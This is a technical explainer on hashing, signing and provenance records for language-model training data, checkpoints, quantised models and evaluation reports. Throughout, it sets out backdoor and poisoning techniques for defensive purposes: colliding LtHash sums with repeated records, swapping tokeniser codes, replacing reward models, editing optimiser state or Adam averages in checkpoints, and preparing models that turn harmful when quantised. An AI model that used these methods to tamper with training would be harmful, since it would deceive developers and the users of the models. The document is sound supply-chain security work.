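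In the real version, q is 65,536 and each digest has many more numbers. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes using the hash to keep copies of a configuration database consistent, with digests of 2 kilobytes, or 1,024 numbers. Gan and Ghodsi apply it to training data, keeping a running sum for each provider as batches reach the graphics processor. They hash the raw data, such as an image's pixels, before any cropping or rotation, so random changes during training don't affect the check.

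Their digests are only 64 bytes long, or 32 numbers. That is long enough for an ordinary hash but short for a sum, because an attacker who can write many records can search for a combination that adds up to the right total. The 2-kilobyte version is safer, and the company needs only one such sum per provider.

Repeated records are another weakness. In the toy example, ten copies of any record add up to (0, 0), and in the real version 65,536 copies do the same. An attacker could add that many copies of one poisoned conversation to D1 without changing its LtHash value. The company can prevent this by hashing a unique number with each conversation and rejecting any number that appears twice. *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (2016) describes a hash designed for multisets, which can contain the same item more than once.

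A set hash also can't replace a Merkle tree for audits. Anyone can subtract any record's digest from the total, whether or not the record was in the set, so the subtraction doesn't prove that the record was included. The total is also complete only after the program has read every record. If any were altered, the model has already trained on them by then, and the company has to go back to an earlier checkpoint or start again.

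### When to sign

The company should sign outside data as soon as it arrives. If the supplier has also signed the data, the company should check that signature before adding its own. It should keep the supplier's signature, which shows whether a later problem began with the supplier.

After that, each lasting change produces a new dataset with its own record. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend giving the transformed data a separate provenance document that links to the original. The company would keep D0 as it is and sign a statement that lists the digests of D0, the cleaning code and D1. If a bug in the cleaning code is found later, the company can clean D0 again. Overwriting D0 would save some storage, but nobody could then tell a cleaning error from a fault in the source.

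If the training program changes data only temporarily, such as by flipping images at random as it loads them, the company can record the code and the random seed instead of storing every flipped copy. Similarly, the NSA guidance calls for a new entry only when someone makes a lasting change to a record. It also advises checking the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

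The support archive has no fixed version because new conversations reach it every hour. For data like this, MLCommons recommends publishing digests for finished files and waiting to publish one for the file that is still changing until it is complete. With one file per day, only today's file lacks a digest. For training, the company should copy the files it needs at a set moment and sign the copy as D0. Otherwise, M1's record would point to an archive that has since changed.

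In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its training text during the run, so that text cannot be copied beforehand. The training program can instead hash each batch as it uses it, add the digest to an append-only list and sign the list at intervals.

### Inputs that are easy to miss

Fine-tuning uses many inputs besides conversations. One is M0, which the company has to check like any other downloaded model. The inputs below get less attention.

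| Input | What an attacker could do with it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Training and cleaning code | Add poisoned text while the program runs | The digest of the reviewed version |
| Software libraries | Change the training from inside a trusted package | The digest of every installed package, or of the whole software image |
| Configuration | Make the program read one supplier's data 20 times | The digest of the final settings, including any that an engineer typed by hand |
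| Tokeniser | Give words the wrong integer codes | The digest of the tokeniser's files |
| Training and test split | Move test questions into the training data | The digest of both lists |
| Human ratings | Reverse which answer a rater preferred | One digest over the question, both answers and the choice |
| Reward model | Reward harmful answers | The digest of its weights and settings |

Changing a small file such as the tokeniser can make a large signed file wrong. If someone swaps the codes for "refund" and "replacement" before the tokenising job runs, M1 learns from conversations in which customers ask for one and agents discuss the other. D1 is unchanged, and D2 has a valid signature despite being wrong, because the tokenising job wrote and signed it. The company would notice the swap only if it had also recorded the tokeniser's digest and checked it before the job started.

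A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning and is usually trained on people's ratings. Someone who replaces it can change what M1 learns without changing any signed dataset. Some developers use another company's model as the judge over the internet, so they have no weights to hash. They can still record the judge's name and version, the instructions they gave it and the scores it returned.

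*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other small files that publishers often add or edit after signing the weights. Signing the whole bundle, including these files, and checking it each time the model runs prevents the attack. *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking training runs, applies the same approach by committing to the starting model, the dataset and a training policy, which includes the optimiser, batch size, stopping rule and preprocessing.

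A company that lists its inputs by hand will probably miss some. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to collect the list automatically. Code that loads data can log what it reads, but it misses files that a program opens another way. Low-level storage logs capture every file, but often don't make clear which dataset a file belongs to. The strictest way is to run each job in a sandbox that blocks any file not on a declared list, but this works only if the organisation makes every team use the sandbox.

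### Guessable records

Someone with a digest can often guess the short record it came from, though a long conversation is hard to guess. If each record contains a customer number and a rating from one to five, anyone who knows the number needs at most five guesses to find the rating. A modern graphics card can hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in seconds.

Inclusion proofs routinely reveal such digests. An auditor who checks r1 in a four-record tree receives h2, the digest of r2, and can test guesses of r2 against it.

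To prevent this guessing, the company adds a long random value, called a salt, to the record and hashes them together as H(salt ‖ record). The guesser would have to guess the salt too, which is infeasible. To prove that a record is in the dataset, the company reveals the record and its salt, and the auditor recomputes the digest. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses a random value in this way to hide what it commits to. The company still can't switch to a different record later, because that would require finding a hash collision.

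Every record needs its own salt. If the whole dataset shared one, the first proof would reveal it, and the auditor could then test guesses about all the other records. Separate 16-byte salts add only 16 megabytes to a million conversations.

Salts make it harder to find the same record in different datasets. If a supplier's conversations turn out to be poisoned, the company needs to search all its datasets for them, but each conversation has a different salted digest in each dataset. The company can keep a private index of unsalted digests for these searches and tightly restrict who can read it. Salts have no use in public image lists, because the images are already public and every user must be able to recompute the digests.

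When the auditor shouldn't see even the record in question, a zero-knowledge proof can prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the trainer can use one to prove that each batch came from the committed dataset without revealing which records were in it. *ZKPROV* (2025) has the same aim for signed datasets, with patient records as a main example.

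### Deleting a conversation

Suppose a customer asks the company to delete a conversation that is already in D1. The NSA guidance recommends an append-only signed database where feasible but notes that an organisation may need to delete older material. These aims conflict directly only if the append-only record contains the conversation itself. If the company stores only digests in the record and keeps the text elsewhere, it can erase the text and leave the digest. The Merkle root stays the same, and the proofs for every other conversation still work.

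Someone who guesses the conversation could still confirm the guess against the remaining digest, so the company should erase the salt too. This requires an independent random salt for each record. Some systems save space by computing all their salts from one master key, but anyone who holds that key can recreate an erased salt. Erasing the text and the salt may or may not count as deletion in law.

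Salting matters for set hashes too. If the company publishes D1's LtHash value before and after the deletion, anyone can subtract one from the other to get the deleted conversation's digest. That digest reveals nothing useful if the conversation was hashed with a salt.

Deletion also weakens the audit trail. Nobody can check what the erased conversation said, and an insider could use a false privacy request to remove evidence of poisoning. The company should therefore require a second person to approve each deletion and add a signed entry with the record's position, the date and the reason, but not the record's content.

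The company also has to find every copy. The conversation is in D0 as raw text, in D1 as cleaned text and in D2 as integer codes, which anyone with the tokeniser can turn back into words. Links between the three datasets make the copies easy to find. But M1 was already trained on the conversation, and erasing the text does not change its weights. The entry for the deletion should therefore name the models trained on the old version, so that the company knows which ones to retrain if it also has to remove the conversation's influence.

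## How is a trained model hashed and signed?

When fine-tuning ends, M1 is a folder containing four weight files of about 4 gigabytes each, a configuration file, a tokeniser and a chat template, which turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model reads. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a format for signing such a folder as one unit. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.

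### The signing steps

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) is the open-source library for the format. To sign M1, the company runs one command, and the program does the following:

1. It hashes every file in the folder. It can also hash a very large file in pieces.
2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest in canonical form, a fixed order and layout, so that the same files always produce the same text. It also computes a root digest over the whole list, which other records can use to refer to M1.
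4. It writes the manifest into an in-toto statement, places the statement in an envelope and signs it.
5. It saves the envelope with the verification material, such as a certificate, in a small file known as a Sigstore bundle.

In simplified form, M1's manifest looks like this:

```
Model:        M1
Root digest:  5be0…
Type:         model_signing/signature/v1.0
Hashing:      whole files, SHA-256

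chat_template.jinja      d26b…
config.json              a41f…
tokenizer.json           77d3…
weights-1.safetensors    9c02…
weights-2.safetensors    41ee…
weights-3.safetensors    e85a…
weights-4.safetensors    0b97…
```

The bundle is detached, meaning it sits beside the model and leaves the model's files unchanged. CoSAI prefers this to storing the signature inside the model, which would require a separate extension for every model format.

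A single manifest also prevents an attacker from mixing genuine files from different models. If the company signed each file separately, an attacker could combine M1's weights with the tokeniser from the company's previous model. Both signatures would verify, but the model would receive the wrong integer codes and give nonsense answers. With one manifest, the check fails because the old tokeniser's digest doesn't match the one listed.

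### Files outside the manifest

The manifest protects only the files it lists, and the signer can leave files out. By default, the library skips files belonging to the version-control program git. An example in Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation also skips README.md, which often contains the model's description. Anyone who can write to the folder could then change the licence or test scores in that description without invalidating the signature.

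A file added after signing normally makes the check fail, because the folder no longer matches the manifest. Version 1.1.0 of the library added an option to ignore such files, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. The option is convenient when a download tool leaves its own files in the folder, but it is dangerous if the serving software loads whatever it finds there, since an attacker could add a second chat template or a code file without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole bundle.

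Some additions are legitimate. Suppose the company signs M1 in March, and in June an outside laboratory tests it and adds a signed report to the same folder. The addition would make the March signature fail. ralphbean (2025), a developer working on the library, proposed leaving attestation files out of the model's signature by default, so that people can add them over time. But somebody could then delete an unfavourable report unnoticed, so a bank that relies on the laboratory's report should refuse to run M1 without it.

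### How a recipient verifies the model

Before the bank checks M1, it has to decide whose signature it will accept. The library has no default for this. To verify one of IBM's Granite models, for example, the user enters the expected address, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, as IBM instructs. The bank then works through four checks:

1. It compares the signer's identity with its policy.
2. It checks the signature on the manifest.
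3. It hashes the files on its own disk, using the same settings as the signer, and compares every path and digest with the manifest.
4. It applies any other rules it has, such as a ban on file formats that can run code.

If any check fails, the bank should not load the model.

The policy should name the model and its version as well as the signer. Otherwise, as Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older version or a different model from the same company. The strictest policy is to record the root digest of the copy the bank tested and accept only a model with that digest.

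The bank also needs a trustworthy copy of the signer's certificate. In NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the customer downloads the model, signature and certificate from NVIDIA's catalogue service. An attacker who took over that service could replace all three. A customer who saved the certificate earlier, or obtained it another way, would notice the change.

### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

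The format works with several kinds of key, and they fail in different ways.

| Signing method | What an attacker needs | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in a file | A copy of the file | The public key or a certificate |
| Long-lived key in a hardware device | Access to the device while signing | The public key or a certificate |
| Short-lived Sigstore certificate | Control of the account or automated job that signs | The expected identity and login provider |

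A long-lived key is simple and works offline, but a thief can use it until the company notices and tells everyone to stop trusting it. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 is a poor example of this risk, though CoSAI uses it as one. The attackers inserted their code into SolarWinds's build system, and the company then signed the result with its own key, so short-lived certificates would not have stopped them.

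Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends using short-lived certificates by default. The training job obtains a certificate tied to its own identity or a developer's, and the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The company has no signing key to guard afterwards. The bank can still verify M1 years later, because the transparency log shows that the job signed it while the certificate was valid.

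The identity can belong to an automated job on a service such as GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. This is usually better than a person's account, because the bank's policy can then accept M1 only if the company's release job signed it, and reject a signature an employee makes from a laptop. The company still has to control who can edit that job.

Short-lived certificates depend on outside services, so Kliukovkin suggests ordinary keys or certificates for systems cut off from the internet. A public log also reveals who signed something and when, which could be awkward for an unreleased model. The library supports private Sigstore installations for companies that want to avoid this.

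### When to sign and when to check

The type line in M1's manifest is the same for every signer, and it means only that the listed files make up the model. The bank can tell only from the signer's identity whether a signature means that the training job produced these weights or that the release team published them. The company should therefore give the training job and the release team separate identities.

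Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training, then verifying it when it is uploaded to a hub, deployed or used to start another training run. Google adds that this works only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Whether to sign intermediate checkpoints is a separate decision.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* places signing later, just before publication and after training, optimisation and packaging, so a customer can't detect earlier edits from the signature alone. The signature also identifies the publisher, who may not have trained the model. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue includes Meta's Llama 3.1. A customer who verifies that copy learns that NVIDIA published it but still has to trust NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta.

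The last check should happen as close as possible to when the serving program loads the model. Many companies serve models on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Kubernetes operators can check a program's signature before it starts, but the model usually arrives after that check. Kliukovkin found that producers had begun to sign models, but enforcing those signatures at this stage of deployment was still manual.

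Kliukovkin proposes putting the check in the component that downloads the model for KServe, a widely used serving platform. If the files don't match or the signature is missing, the serving program never starts. The proposal also has a mode that only issues warnings, which is useful while a company is adding signatures to old models but doesn't stop an attack. KServe's developers were still reviewing the design in July 2026.

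Even then, another program with write access could change M1 in the short time between the check and loading. The serving program may also reload the files without a new check if it crashes and restarts automatically. Making the folder read-only for every other program reduces the risk, and repeating the check at each restart would reduce it further.

### Models made from other models

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that M1 must be hashed and signed again after every fine-tune, quantisation or other change. Each new model also needs a record of its parent.

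| New model | What changes | Parent to record |
|---|---|---|
| M1 in another file format | The bytes, but not the weights | M1 |
| Q1, the quantised version | The precision of the weights | M1 |
| An adapter, a small file of extra weights for use with a base model | The base stays the same, but its behaviour changes | The exact base model |
| A merge, which combines the weights of several models | All or most weights | Every model in the merge, and its share |
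| A further fine-tune of M1 | Some or all weights | M1 |

An adapter is the easiest of these to get wrong. If the company trains an adapter for M1 and a customer loads it with M0, both files have valid signatures, but nobody has tested them together, so the serving machine should check that the adapter and model match.

Investigators can sometimes infer a model's lineage when nobody has signed a record of it. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a program that first compares two models' configurations and then, if necessary, their weights. One test compares the geometry of the numbers that represent each token, which tends to survive fine-tuning. A close match is good evidence that two models share an ancestor, but it doesn't show who made the changes or whether they were honest.

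### Did Q1 really come from M1?

A dishonest converter could add a backdoor to Q1 and still sign it correctly. The risk is greatest on public hubs, where the person who quantises a model often has no connection to the company that trained it. The direct test is to convert M1 again and compare the digests.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders could do this. In August 2026 they studied the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, a common format for running quantised models on ordinary computers. Two had no model weights in the format, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly. Part of this result was inevitable, because GGUF has no field for the compiler and its settings. For 148 of the repositories, the original weights and any calibration data were available, at least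 in principle.

The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four of these repositories. Using only the published descriptions and files, they matched one. The descriptions had left out a compiler setting and the recipe, which gives the number format for each tensor, or block of weights. After adding both, the researchers matched seven files on an x86 computer and five on an Arm computer.

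The compiler setting affects whether a program computing a × b + c rounds once, at the end, or twice, after the multiplication and again after the addition. The small difference can make the converter choose a different scale for a group of weights, which changes the stored numbers. With default settings, the two kinds of processor gave different files in three of the four formats tested. Making both round twice removed the differences. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06 per cent, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

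Calibration is harder to repeat. Many converters use an importance file, which records which weights matter most when the model reads sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and got slightly different values, which changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The company therefore has to keep the importance file itself, since the text it came from isn't enough. A useful record for Q1 would look like this:

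```
Model:        Q1, root digest 2c7e…
Parent:       M1, root digest 5be0…
Converter:    release number and digest
Build:        x86-64, two-step rounding
Recipe:       number format of every tensor
Calibration:  importance file, digest 8f13…
Other parts:  digests of tokeniser and chat template
```

The company would sign this as a separate attestation alongside Q1's ordinary manifest. An auditor with M1 and the importance file could then repeat the conversion.

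Accepting a conversion that is only nearly identical leaves room for an attack. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and Tsai estimated that an attacker could hide about two million small edits among the differences that honest conversions produce. They also made a targeted attack by slightly changing the numbers for a single token. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical checks detected the change, but an exact comparison of digests would have.

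An attacker can prepare a full-precision model that behaves well until somebody quantises it. Converting that model without any tampering produces a harmful Q1, and repeating the conversion gives the same file, so an exact match doesn't show that Q1 is safe. The company needs to test Q1's behaviour as well as M1's.

### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and CoSAI calls NGC the first major hub to offer signatures at scale. NVIDIA's serving software compares checksums automatically, but to verify a signature, a customer must find the model's version, download three items and run a separate command.

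Other companies have adopted model signing more tentatively. IBM signs its Granite models but labels the feature experimental, and Red Hat's *rh model signing* is a technology preview. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and Help Net Security reports that many open repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from or how it has changed.

As of mid-2026, the library's latest release was version 1.1.1, from October 2025. Sigstore classifies it as alpha software, though NVIDIA already uses the format for its public catalogue.

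The library can hash a folder of data files just as it hashes a folder of weights, and Maruseac and colleagues list datasets among the files that one manifest can include. But the library works on files and pieces of files, so it can't produce the proofs for single conversations that the company needs for D1. The signed manifest still doesn't include provenance. Sigstore's separate project for ML provenance produces provenance statements, and CoSAI expects the signing library to support them in a future release.

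## Which intermediate artefacts should be recorded?

The signing library works on any folder of files, so the company could sign the output of every step in its pipeline. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that does almost this much, hashing every artefact that enters or leaves a pipeline. But a training run also produces a lot of data that never leaves it. If the program trains on 100 conversations at a time, it updates the weights 10,000 times. Each update needs a gradient, which has one number for every weight, showing which way to change it. At 16 bits per number, the gradients total 160 terabytes, while the model takes up 16 gigabytes.

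Spoczynski and colleagues suggest full verification at critical stages and lighter checks in between, and let each organisation decide which stages are critical.

### Four tests

Four questions settle most cases:

1. **Will anyone read the artefact again later?** If so, somebody could change it in the meantime. The company should hash it now and check the hash before the next use.
2. **Does it pass between people, machines or companies?** The recipient then needs to know who made it, so the company should sign the digest.
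3. **Does a release decision rest on it?** If so, the company should sign it and keep it, because someone may dispute the decision a year later.
4. **Can the company recompute it exactly from recorded inputs?** If so, it can delete the file after use and keep only the digest.

An artefact needs no record when nobody rereads it, passes it on or relies on it for a release, even if the company could never recompute it. A digest without a signature is enough when a single job writes a file and reads it back, as long as the job keeps the digest where an attacker can't change it.

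### Data, order and random seeds

The tokenising job reads D1 days after the cleaning job writes it, so the company should hash and sign D1. Whether it also has to keep D1 depends on whether the cleaning is repeatable. Fixed rules give the same result every time, but a language model that removes customers' names may treat the same conversation differently on a second run. Anyone with D1 and the tokeniser can recreate D2 exactly, so the company can sign D2, train on it, then delete it.

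The training program usually shuffles the data using a random seed. The seed is only a few bytes, but it gives the same order only if the program uses it in the same way. *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* (2026) lists a failure in which a run finishes normally although its random numbers or restored state differ from the plan. Recording the order itself is safer. For a million conversations, the order is a 4-megabyte list with one digest. *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (2026) uses file hashes in this way to tie each result to the order of the batches that follow.

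### What a resumable checkpoint contains

*CropCop* (2026) describes training a plant-disease model on a service that limits the length of each session, so the run had to stop and resume. Its checkpoints held the weights, the optimiser state, the learning-rate schedule, the random state, the position in the data, the step count and a fingerprint of the configuration, among other things. For C5, the main parts would look like this:

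| Part of C5 | Approximate size | What an attacker could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, at 16 bits each | 16 GB | Add a backdoor |
| Optimiser state | 96 GB | Change the weights after the run resumes |
| Learning-rate schedule and step count | Under 1 KB | Make later updates too large, or end the run early |
| Position in the data | Under 1 KB | Skip or repeat chosen conversations |
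| Random state | A few KB | Change the shuffling from then on |
| Configuration digest | 32 bytes | Hide a switch to different settings |

The size of the optimiser state comes from *FFTrainer* (2025), which gives 12 bytes per parameter for Adam, a common optimiser. Typically, 4 of those bytes hold a more precise copy of the weight, and the other 8 hold two running averages. The 16-bit weights therefore make up only a seventh of C5.

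Suppose a company hashes only the 16-bit weights in a checkpoint. Some mixed-precision training also keeps a more precise copy of the weights in the optimiser state. It applies each update to that copy, then rounds the result to get the new 16-bit weights. An attacker can replace the precise copy with a backdoored one and leave the 16-bit weights alone. The hash check then passes, and the first update after training resumes overwrites the genuine weights with the attacker's.

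Editing the running averages works too, though more slowly. At each step Adam moves a weight by η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate, m is the running average of that weight's gradients and v is the running average of their squares. With the usual settings, m keeps 90 per cent of its value from one step to the next. If the attacker adds δ to m, and v barely changes, the extra movement is:

η·δ/√v × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 9·η·δ/√v

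With η = 0.00001 and √v = 0.0001, adding 0.01 to m moves the weight by 0.009, almost all of it within 50 steps. The attacker can choose a different δ for every weight, so the altered averages could put a whole backdoor into the model, although later training might partly undo it.

An attacker can also change the position in the data, which is even smaller. Suppose D2 contains 20,000 conversations in which agents refuse to take card numbers, and they come next in the order. If the attacker moves the position forward by 20,000, M1 is never trained on them, even though D2 and the weights in C5 are both genuine.

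The company can't rely on training curves to reveal any of this, because an interruption leaves no trace in them when the program restores everything correctly. *Checkmate* (2025) trained an image model for 500 steps without a break, then again, stopping at every second step to restore the weights and optimiser state. The two runs had identical loss, a measure of the model's error, throughout.

A bad restore can also go unnoticed. *Plumbline* (2026) reports a case in which the loading code swapped the rows and columns of 32 matrices in an open model. The matrices were square, so the swap did not change their shapes. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell during training, and the run passed its convergence checks. A file hash would not have revealed the mistake, because the file was correct and the code misread it. The company can detect such errors by recording C5's loss on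 a fixed set of conversations and measuring it again after loading.

### One root hash for many machines

A large run splits each checkpoint across machines. With eight machines, each would hold about 14 gigabytes of C5. The company could give the whole checkpoint one root hash like this:

1. Each machine copies its part of the state after the same update, number 5,000.
2. It hashes that part in memory, before writing it to shared storage.
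3. It sends the part's name, update number and digest to a coordinating program.
4. The coordinator confirms that it has all eight parts from update 5,000, sorts the digests by name and builds a Merkle tree over them.
5. It signs the root together with the run's name and the update number, then marks C5 as complete.

If the update numbers were not compared, one machine could contribute an old part from update 4,000. Every part would have a correct digest, but the checkpoint would mix states from two different updates.

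Marking C5 as complete last also guards against crashes. *CropCop* similarly wrote each checkpoint under a temporary name and renamed it at the end, so a half-written file never looked valid. *Crash-Consistent Checkpointing for AI Training on macOS/APFS* (2025) concludes that programs can't rely on the file system to keep checkpoints consistent and need their own checks.

A root can also cover several checkpoints. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) records one root for each epoch, or pass through the data. Each root covers the weights, the optimiser state, the order of the batches and the state of any random changes to the data. This keeps the public record short, but a root published at the end of an epoch can't protect a run that crashes halfway through. The company makes only one pass through D2, so it needs a root for each checkpoint.

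Large runs often keep several full copies of the model on different groups of machines. Only one copy has to go into the checkpoint, but comparing digests across the copies is still useful because the digests should match. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes hash checks that exposed faulty processors making silent arithmetic errors. The checks also exposed a bug in the checkpointing code, which had changed the number format of some optimiser settings in one process.

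If the company resumes training on 16 machines, the program will divide the state differently when it next saves, and the files will have new digests even where the values are the same. Hashing each named block of weights instead of each file avoids this, but Sigstore's library can't do it.

### Checking the hash before loading

Long training runs often resume from checkpoints, and each time they could load a file that has been replaced. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training, or about one every three hours.

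The check has to come before the program opens the checkpoint, because opening it can be dangerous. A comment in Kempner Institute's *Source code for kempnerforge.checkpoint.manager* explains that loading the file with the schedule and data position can run any code placed in it. On shared storage, anyone who can write to a colleague's checkpoint folder can run code in their training job the next time it resumes.

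The program also needs to check that it is loading the latest checkpoint. C2 has a valid signature too, so an attacker could replace C5 with it and undo 3,000 updates. The job should keep the number and root of its latest checkpoint outside the checkpoint folder. It should also log the root of the checkpoint it loads, which must equal the root it logged when saving. *OVIG* builds in this rule by treating the end of one stretch of training and the start of the next as a single committed state.

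File names are a poor substitute for hashes, as two cases from Pythia show. Pythia is a family of open models whose public checkpoints researchers use to study how training proceeds.

*Lagged Coupling* (2026) found that checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-parameter model with different step numbers contained identical weights. The researchers noticed only because their program required every checkpoint to have a different digest. Checking file sizes or loading the checkpoints would not have revealed the problem. The digest rule would have missed a fault in the 1-billion-parameter model, whose checkpoint for step 116,000 comes from a different run, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026). That checkpoint has the wrong contents but a unique digest. Signed digests from the original training jobs would have exposed both faults.

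The right response to a failed check depends on the job. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a language model trained by machines around the world, workers download each new checkpoint in pieces, reassemble it and compare its SHA-256 digest with the trainers' value. If the digests differ, the worker discards the checkpoint and waits for the next one, because a second download would probably arrive too late to be useful. The company's run can't skip to a later checkpoint, so it should go back to C4.

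A matching digest doesn't show that the state was right when the job saved it. *SCOUT* (2026) therefore resumes only from checkpoints that have passed a test involving repeated computation.

### Does every checkpoint need a signature?

In 2024 Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that signing every checkpoint is preferable for long jobs in shared environments, because an attacker could otherwise force a job to load a corrupted checkpoint after an interruption. But Google's signing library left checkpoint signing off by default, because checkpoints can be huge and signing can add delays. Google was looking at ways to do the work in parallel.

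In April 2025, Google still described automatic signing inside training frameworks as a goal. CoSAI's guidance of September 2025, which had a Google editor, advises signing early. That advice could include checkpoints, but the guidance doesn't mention them specifically, and it leaves the exact timing to depend on each producer's costs and threats. The documentation for version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's library describes no automatic checkpoint signing, so a training program would have to call the library after each save.

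Signing checkpoints is technically easier than it was, since Gan and Ghodsi's method can hash and sign a checkpoint while it is still in GPU memory. Google's 2024 advice remains sensible for a company that trains for days on rented machines. For a two-hour run on a machine that nobody else can reach, the company gains little from signing ten checkpoints, because the run will probably never read one back.

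When C6 replaces C5 as the latest checkpoint, the company can delete C5 and keep its signed root, unless it wants auditors to be able to repeat parts of the training.

### Reward models

Suppose the company asks support staff to choose between pairs of answers, trains a reward model, R1, on their choices, and uses R1 to improve M1. M1's training job reads R1 throughout the run, and R1 probably comes from a different team. The company usually can't recreate R1 exactly, because small rounding differences between processors build up during training. It should therefore hash, sign and keep R1.

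Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that people periodically rate answers from a particular checkpoint. Each batch of ratings should include that checkpoint's digest, so that if the company later finds a backdoor in checkpoint C6, it can find and discard the ratings of C6's answers.

### Evaluation reports

E1 needs the strongest record of any intermediate artefact, because the decision to release M1 rests on it. A useful version would look like this:

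```
Report:      E1
Model:       M1, root digest 5be0…
Test set:    1,000 questions, digest c41a…
Settings:    system prompt, sampling, seed, digest 90d7…
Grader:      program and version, digest 3e6b…
Answers:     all answers with marks, digest a805…
Result:      850 correct
Signed by:   evaluation team
```

The report includes the model's digest because names and step numbers are ambiguous. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) describes a training run whose researchers abandoned steps 91 to 116 and later resumed. After such a restart, two different checkpoints can both be "step 100". The digest also stops anyone from presenting M1's score as Q1's, so Q1 needs its own report.

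Recording the test set's digest prevents anyone from secretly changing the questions to raise a model's score. M1 answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, or 85 per cent. If someone removes 60 of the questions it failed and keeps the test's name, the score rises to 90.4 per cent with no change to the model. The digest has to cover the questions and expected answers themselves. *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* notes that the hash of a dataset's manifest may identify only the dataset's description, so the contents could change without changing the hash.

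The company should keep the individual answers because a second test may not give the same score. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* reports that the model at step 90 passed 428 of 542 tasks in the first test and 426 when tested again. A score of 700 on M1's test would give an auditor reason to suspect fraud, but a score of 848 would not.

If the company chooses M1 by testing all ten checkpoints and releasing the best, it should sign all ten reports. From the best checkpoint's report alone, nobody could tell how many checkpoints the company had tested.

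Chaudhuri and colleagues were considering running evaluations in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can sign a statement about the code it is running. They would publish the scores as signed attestations, so that people would not have to simply trust the tester.

### Adapters and short-lived data

Customers receive the adapter, so the company should sign it along with the record of its base model. When fine-tuning changes only some of the original layers, a digest for each layer is also useful, and Gan and Ghodsi's system can produce them. If the company trains only the last 4 of M0's 32 layers, an auditor can use these digests to confirm that the other 28 still match M0.

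Gradients and activations, the values a model computes while it processes text, last only moments. Nobody reads them later or bases a release on them, so the company can leave them out of the record. Nguyen and colleagues instead keep a summary of 13 statistics for each update, plus one for every layer they track. For 32 layers and 10,000 updates, this takes about 1.8 megabytes at 4 bytes per number. If gradients pass between organisations, as when several hospitals train a shared model by exchanging updates instead of patient records, each hospital should sign what it sends.

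| Artefact | Read again? | Passed on? | Release rests on it? | Exactly recomputable? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data, D1 | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the cleaning | Hash, sign and keep |
| Tokenised data, D2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Hash and sign; may delete after training |
| Data order and seeds | Yes, on resuming | No | No | Yes, with the same code | Hash as part of each checkpoint |
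| Latest checkpoint | Yes, on resuming | Often | No | Rarely | Hash every part; sign the root on shared systems |
| Replaced checkpoint | No | No | No | Rarely | Keep the root; may delete the files |
| Reward model, R1 | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely | Hash, sign and keep |
| Evaluation report, E1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always | Hash, sign and keep, with the answers |
| Adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes, if released | Rarely | Hash and sign, with the base model's digest |
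| Gradients and activations | No | Only within the job | No | Rarely | Leave out |

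## How are the records of separate stages linked?

If the company signs D0, D1, D2, M1 and Q1 as five separate folders, every signature can be valid without showing that the company trained M1 on this D2. The company may have a dozen tokenised datasets with valid signatures from the same job, and the signatures don't show which one it used. Dates and file names don't establish the link either. The company may sign a dataset on Thursday and an unrelated model on Saturday, and anyone with access can save new data under an old name.

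To link the records, each job has to sign a statement listing the digests of all its inputs and outputs. Two statements are linked when the same digest appears among the outputs of one and the inputs of the other. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds a general move from editable logs to lineage records built on hashes.

### One statement per step

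Five statements cover the pipeline from D0 to Q1:

```
Step       Inputs                            Output      Signer
Collect    support archive, copied 2 Feb     D0 71aa…    collection job
Clean      D0                71aa…           D1 e6f0…    cleaning job
           cleaning code     0c4d…
Tokenise   D1                e6f0…           D2 b92e…    tokenising job
           M0's tokeniser    77d3…
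Fine-tune  M0                3f18…           M1 5be0…    training job
           D2                b92e…
           training code     58c1…
           configuration     a07b…
Quantise   M1                5be0…           Q1 2c7e…    conversion job
           conversion code   6d35…
           importance file   8f13…
```

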